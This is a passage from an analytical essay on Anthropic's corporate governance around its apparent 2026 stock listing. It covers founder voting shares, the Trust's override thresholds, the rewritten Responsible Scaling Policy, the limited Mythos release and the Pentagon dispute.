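If Class F does not count, an override takes 85% of Class A alone, so the founders could block one together if they owned more than 15% of Class A. They own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, and the founders own about a tenth of them. They own a larger fraction of Class A, because it excludes Class N stock. That fraction would exceed 15% only if there were fewer than 11.2 billion Class A shares,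 which would mean that about a third of the company's stock was Class N.

| | Class F counts | Class F does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Can the founders block an override alone? | Yes | Only if they own more than 15% of Class A |
| Can the founders carry one alone? | No, they need about 70% of Class A | No, they need 85% of Class A |
| Can other stockholders carry one against the founders? | No | Only if the founders own 15% of Class A or less, and nearly everyone else votes yes |

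If Class F counts, investors cannot remove the Trust without the founders' consent. If it doesn't, they could in theory, but the founders hold at least a tenth of Class A, so at least 94% of the remaining shares would have to vote yes. Few listed companies could get that many stockholders to vote at all. If the founders deadlocked, Class F shares would be voted in the same proportions as Class A, so an override with 85% of Class A would also get 85% of Class F and pass.

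Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The 85% rule alone would not allow this, because Class E has no general votes and so adds nothing to the founders' 50.1 points. If Mowshowitz is right, employees must have a separate vote on the Trust, which would either replace the 85% rule or apply alongside it.

The descriptions of Class E are consistent with such a vote but don't confirm it. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement refers to "certain limited matters", and Popular AI refers to "specified protections". A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. None of these descriptions mentions the Trust. Mowshowitz was also reading a preliminary document that Anthropic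 could still revise, so the claim is plausible but has not been confirmed against the final prospectus of November 18.

A separate employee vote could protect the Trust, because the founders could not override it without the support of their staff, many of whom presumably joined Anthropic because of its mission. It could also endanger the Trust, because employees who own stock gain when its price rises, and they would be much easier to organize than thousands of outside investors.

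### From investors to founders

Before the listing, the founders, the Series A investors and the other preferred investors could change the Trust's rights only if all three groups agreed, with each group's votes counted separately. Preferred stockholders also elected one of the directors, Yasmin Razavi. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of shares that would give the founders collective control of most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The founders therefore could not have kept control through ordinary shares.

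Class F is a strong defense against investors, because a fund that wanted faster releases could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose a general vote to the founders. It is no defense against the founders, who include the managers the Trust is meant to hold to account. Each founder also held Class A shares worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. A founder who gives away 80% of that, as all seven have promised, will still have about $4 billion tied to the share price.

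The founders may well be more patient than outside investors, and they chose to create the Trust when they could have kept an ordinary board. If they want to delay a dangerous model, Class F helps them withstand investors who object. But the Trust matters most when the founders want to release the model and the trustees do not, and in that case the founders hold the largest block of votes on a general matter.

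### The case for an override

Fried and Reiter argue that an override is a good thing. They study "mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can put a company's mission ahead of its investors' wishes. They think guardians may do too much as well as too little, hurting both investors and the mission, because nobody can vote them out and no incentive ties them to the mission. Most critics expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs money and its staff own stock. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had guardians and a mission in sharp conflict with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

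When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let a board of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked for about two decades. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor bought a stake, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 it overrode the directors' decision by giving the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream there.

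OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part because they thought the company's safety mission required it. According to Fried and Reiter, the firing nearly destroyed the company. Altman returned, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later quit to start possible competitors.

Investors had no power to remove the guardians in either case. Fried and Reiter think the override, which they call a "kill switch", should discourage Anthropic's trustees from starting a similar fight. If it doesn't, they write in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, investors can remove the trustees and the directors the trustees appointed. Fried discloses a possible conflict of interest, having given expert evidence, paid or unpaid, in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes.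 The paper does not identify the dispute.

Two cases are not much evidence, and they can support a different conclusion. The guardians at both companies had strong legal protection and lost anyway, because Unilever found a way around one board and Altman outlasted the other. Their defeat is what damaged the missions, and a kill switch would have let investors defeat them sooner. It would have helped the mission only if it had persuaded the guardians not to start the fight, and only if they were wrong to start it. Whether OpenAI's board was wrong is still disputed. Former directors have testified that Altman misled them, according to Fortune (2026), and a board that cannot trust its chief executive has good reason to act even if doing so causes serious damage.

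Fried and Reiter, who also wrote before Anthropic created Class F, defend the override as a protection for investors. But if Class F counts towards the threshold, investors can use the override only with the founders' permission. It would then give them little protection against trustees whom the founders support, and the trustees most at risk of being overridden would be those who oppose the founders.

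Fried and Reiter concede that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little. The danger grows with the stakes. Suppose the trustees have installed directors who delay the $2 billion model by three months. Collecting votes from 70% of Class A could take weeks, and the founders might decide that the time saved wasn't worth a fight. A two-year pause or the dismissal of Dario Amodei would be worth one. Trustees who foresee this may save their authority for a more important decision, only to face the same threat then. They have no stock to lose, and they could make the founders defend an override in front of customers and regulators, but the trustees would have to be willing to lose their seats.

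## What the record of decisions shows

Trustees would risk their seats only in a serious fight with management, and Anthropic's finances offer many possible grounds for one. The company had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases in the October filing.

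### Where the pressure comes from

The listing did not raise nearly enough to pay for all these commitments. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Mowshowitz put its cash before the listing at $131 billion. Together that is about $238 billion, a little over a quarter of the commitments. At the third quarter's rate, paying the rest would take all of Anthropic's revenue for almost ten years.

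The commitments span many years, and Anthropic could presumably renegotiate some of them. But they make sense only if sales keep growing very fast or investors keep supplying money. A three-month delay to the $2 billion model discussed earlier would cost the equivalent of about 12% of third-quarter revenue, and the company would still have to pay for its data centers.

Amazon and Google are both investors and suppliers, so they can influence Anthropic even though they have no general votes. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from a marketplace for private shares, puts Amazon's commitment at up to $33 billion, some of which depends on Anthropic reaching milestones. A decision that makes Anthropic miss a milestone can therefore cost it money even if no one at Amazon objects. A supplier can also offer worse terms on the next computing contract, or serve its own AI teams first when chips are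 scarce. Both companies have a reason for restraint, since depriving Anthropic of computing power would damage their own holdings. They can also sell their shares. Anthropic explains in its registration statement that these nonvoting shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them, so a large sale could both lower the share price and create new voters.

Anthropic's staff have even more at stake. NPR reports that the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each, or roughly $17 million if the estimate includes the founders' stakes. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price. Each founder would lose about $2.4 billion on paper if the price fell by $10 a share. Employees can press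 their case in meetings or leave for a rival. A falling share price also makes hiring more expensive, because the same number of shares is worth less to employees.

Public investors can't outvote the founders, but they set the share price. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by November 28. Customers can simply buy from someone else. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted in June that some companies were already reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models.

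### What would count as evidence

The clearest proof that Anthropic's structure restrains its founders would be a case in which the trustees, or the directors they elected, stopped something management wanted to do. If investors tried to force the release of a model and failed because they lacked the votes, that would be weaker evidence, since it would show only that the structure protects the founders. A decision by Dario Amodei to hold back a model would be to his credit, but it would be weaker evidence still, because a chief executive with an ordinary board might have done the same.

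The Trust could restrain Anthropic without outsiders knowing, because managers may drop a plan when they expect the directors to object. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed, because companies don't have to publish much about it. The lack of a known clash is therefore only weak evidence that the Trust is ineffective, but it isn't evidence that the Trust works either. Anyone who credits the trustees with quiet influence should be able to point to a plan that changed because of them.

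Critics have to meet the same standard. A decision that favors revenue does not prove that the Trust failed, since the trustees may have agreed with it for good reasons.

### The rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own published rules for the safeguards it applies as its models become more capable. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stricter security and testing than the one below. If Anthropic became able to build more powerful models before it could meet these requirements, it would have to temporarily pause training them. Anthropic also promised not to deploy a model at the third level if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse.

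In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the firm commitment to pause. Under the new version, as TIME described it, Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It moved some of the stricter measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

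Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors continued. The argument is that if the most careful developer stops, less careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses both its influence and its access to the models most worth studying. Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to the market.

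Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomed the emphasis on transparency but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that causes alarm. Another problem with Kaplan's reasoning is that a promise to pause matters mainly when competitors carry on, because a company gives up little by pausing when everyone else does too. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so the reason it later withdrew it was foreseeable. But the company had described the first version as an early attempt that would need rapid correction, and it had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, which they mostly had not done.

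A pause would have interrupted the fastest growth in the company's history, and might also have frightened the investors and suppliers the next model depended on.

The 2023 version of the policy required the board to consult the trustees before approving any change, but the board could lawfully act against their advice. The Trust's appointees also could not have outvoted the other directors in February, when the policy was rewritten. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the Trust, dates the announcement of its board majority to April 14, 2026, about seven weeks after the rewrite.

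The trustees' advice is not public. They may have objected and lost, or they may have found Kaplan's argument convincing, as thoughtful people outside the company did. The rewrite therefore shows that Anthropic could remove its most costly safety promise without the trustees' consent, but it doesn't prove that the Trust is powerless. Losing that promise also makes the trustees' job harder. Under the old policy, a trustee without a technical background could ask whether the company had met a published requirement and, if not, why it was still training models. That trustee now has to argue with management about who is ahead in the race and how large a risk counts as significant.

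### The limited release of Mythos

Two months later, on April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, a skill as useful to criminals as to people who repair software. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

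Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model from general release, though nobody outside the company can say how much. The loss was probably smaller than it looks, because the partners included some of the world's largest buyers of AI, and Anthropic's announcement signaled to every other customer that it had a model too powerful to sell. A general release followed by a wave of break-ins could have harmed the company far more through lawsuits and lost trust. A board that cared only about long-term profit might have made the same choice.

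The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release. This is the strongest evidence in the record that the Trust influenced a product decision, and it suggests that management discussed a major release with the trustees beforehand. But management may already have decided to limit it. The episode would be better evidence of a working check if, for example, management had dropped an earlier plan for a general release after the trustees objected, but no such plan is publicly known. The announcement also came a week before Anthropic said that Trust appointees had become a majority of the board, so any influence the trustees had came from advice and from the majority they were about to have.

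The decision to hold back Mythos is better evidence about Anthropic's founders than about its public benefit status or Trust. It shows that the founders will delay a valuable model when the danger is concrete, technical staff can demonstrate it, and large customers benefit from the delay. A much harder test would be a model whose dangers are speculative and whose delay helps only competitors.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

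The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in early 2026 it demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In late February Dario Amodei said publicly that the company could not in good conscience agree. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

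The contract was small, about 1% of what Anthropic later earned in a single quarter. The label was much more dangerous because it could force military contractors to drop Claude as well. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation that rested on another law. In June, Axios described the dispute as still unresolved. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's October filing also lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

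Of the three decisions, this is the best evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a serious loss for a principle. But Anthropic refused only two uses of Claude and was otherwise willing to sell to the military. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, points out that the Pentagon relied heavily on Anthropic's technology in its war on Iran.

In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, the law professor Eldar argues that Anthropic's structure helps explain its response. In his view, the structure has kept Anthropic more focused on its mission than OpenAI but left it with less strategic flexibility. Other explanations fit the contrast between the two companies' responses equally well. The companies also have different founders, customers and relations with the Trump administration, and two companies are too few to separate the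 effect of the structure from the effect of the people.

The trustees have no documented part in the decision. Amodei made the refusal in public, and there is no sign that any director had to push him. Public benefit status probably helped a little, because it gives directors less to fear from stockholders' lawsuits when they lose revenue for the sake of outsiders. The founders did not get their 50.1% of the vote until the listing, so the company withstood its most expensive known test of principle without what is now its strongest defense against investors. That reflects well on the founders' character, but it also weakens the argument that they needed the extra votes to stay faithful to the mission.

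### Forecasts for a listed company

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports an interview from the same day in which he compared progress in AI to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles per hour instead of 60. He said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and use the surplus to build the model properly.

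Anthropic made more cautious promises to investors than it did on stage. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic indicates in its October filing that it does not fully maximize profits, but it plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not others do the same, but it treats the rest of its plan to slow frontier model development as something the whole industry must do together. Mowshowitz also finds that its core business plan is to have AI systems build better AI systems, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. These statements are hard to reconcile with its public pledge to take as long as necessary. If rivals refuse to slow down, Anthropic will have to break that pledge or abandon the plan it presented to investors.

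Those who expect Anthropic to keep its promise can point to the founders' votes. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report, describes the founders' company as a way to serve the common good while insulating the leaders from market forces. Anthropic also keeps the cash from the listing, because stockholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares but cannot ask the company for their money back. By contrast, a private company that needs a new funding round every few months has to please its investors each time. Amodei similarly said that the listing strengthened the company financially and therefore strengthened its resolve.

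Tangermann predicts the opposite, that a listed Anthropic will answer to its stockholders first. The directors' balancing duty makes this legally wrong, but it is more plausible as a prediction about behavior. No voting rule can make a supplier deliver chips, a researcher stay, or an investor pay a high price for new shares. Axios suggested that public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock, in which case Anthropic would have to issue more shares to buy the same computing power. Its commitments exceed its cash by more than $600 billion, so it will probably need investors' goodwill again.

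Google is an uncomfortable precedent. As Ortutay recalls, its 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it. Google's founders also kept control through shares with extra votes, which protected them from other stockholders but could not stop the founders and managers from changing their minds as the business grew. Anthropic's promise is firmer than Google's motto because its purpose is written into its charter and the Trust elects most of its board.

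Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights, is also concerned about what the founders might do. In November he discussed on Frazier's Lawfare podcast, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Later that month he gave NPR an example of how Anthropic's commitment could fail, in which the trustees want to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests and the founders and employees "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights."

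NPR reports that dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the voting stockholders. If that is right, the rule is quite different from the 85% threshold in the 2024 charter, and any founder who sided with the trustees could block the dissolution. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the majority, the seven of them could dissolve the Trust without anyone else's support. But Tallarita mentions employees, which suggests that the founders would need some help, as Mowshowitz also concluded.

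Whether employees would give that help is hard to predict. They know more about the models than any trustee, and some have objected in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and on the day of the listing he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters. Such objections can embarrass management in front of customers and regulators, but each such resignation also leaves one fewer person inside the company to argue for caution. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. New recruits join a company worth over $1 trillion and receive much of their pay in its stock, and they will make up a growing share of the employees whose support the founders would seek.
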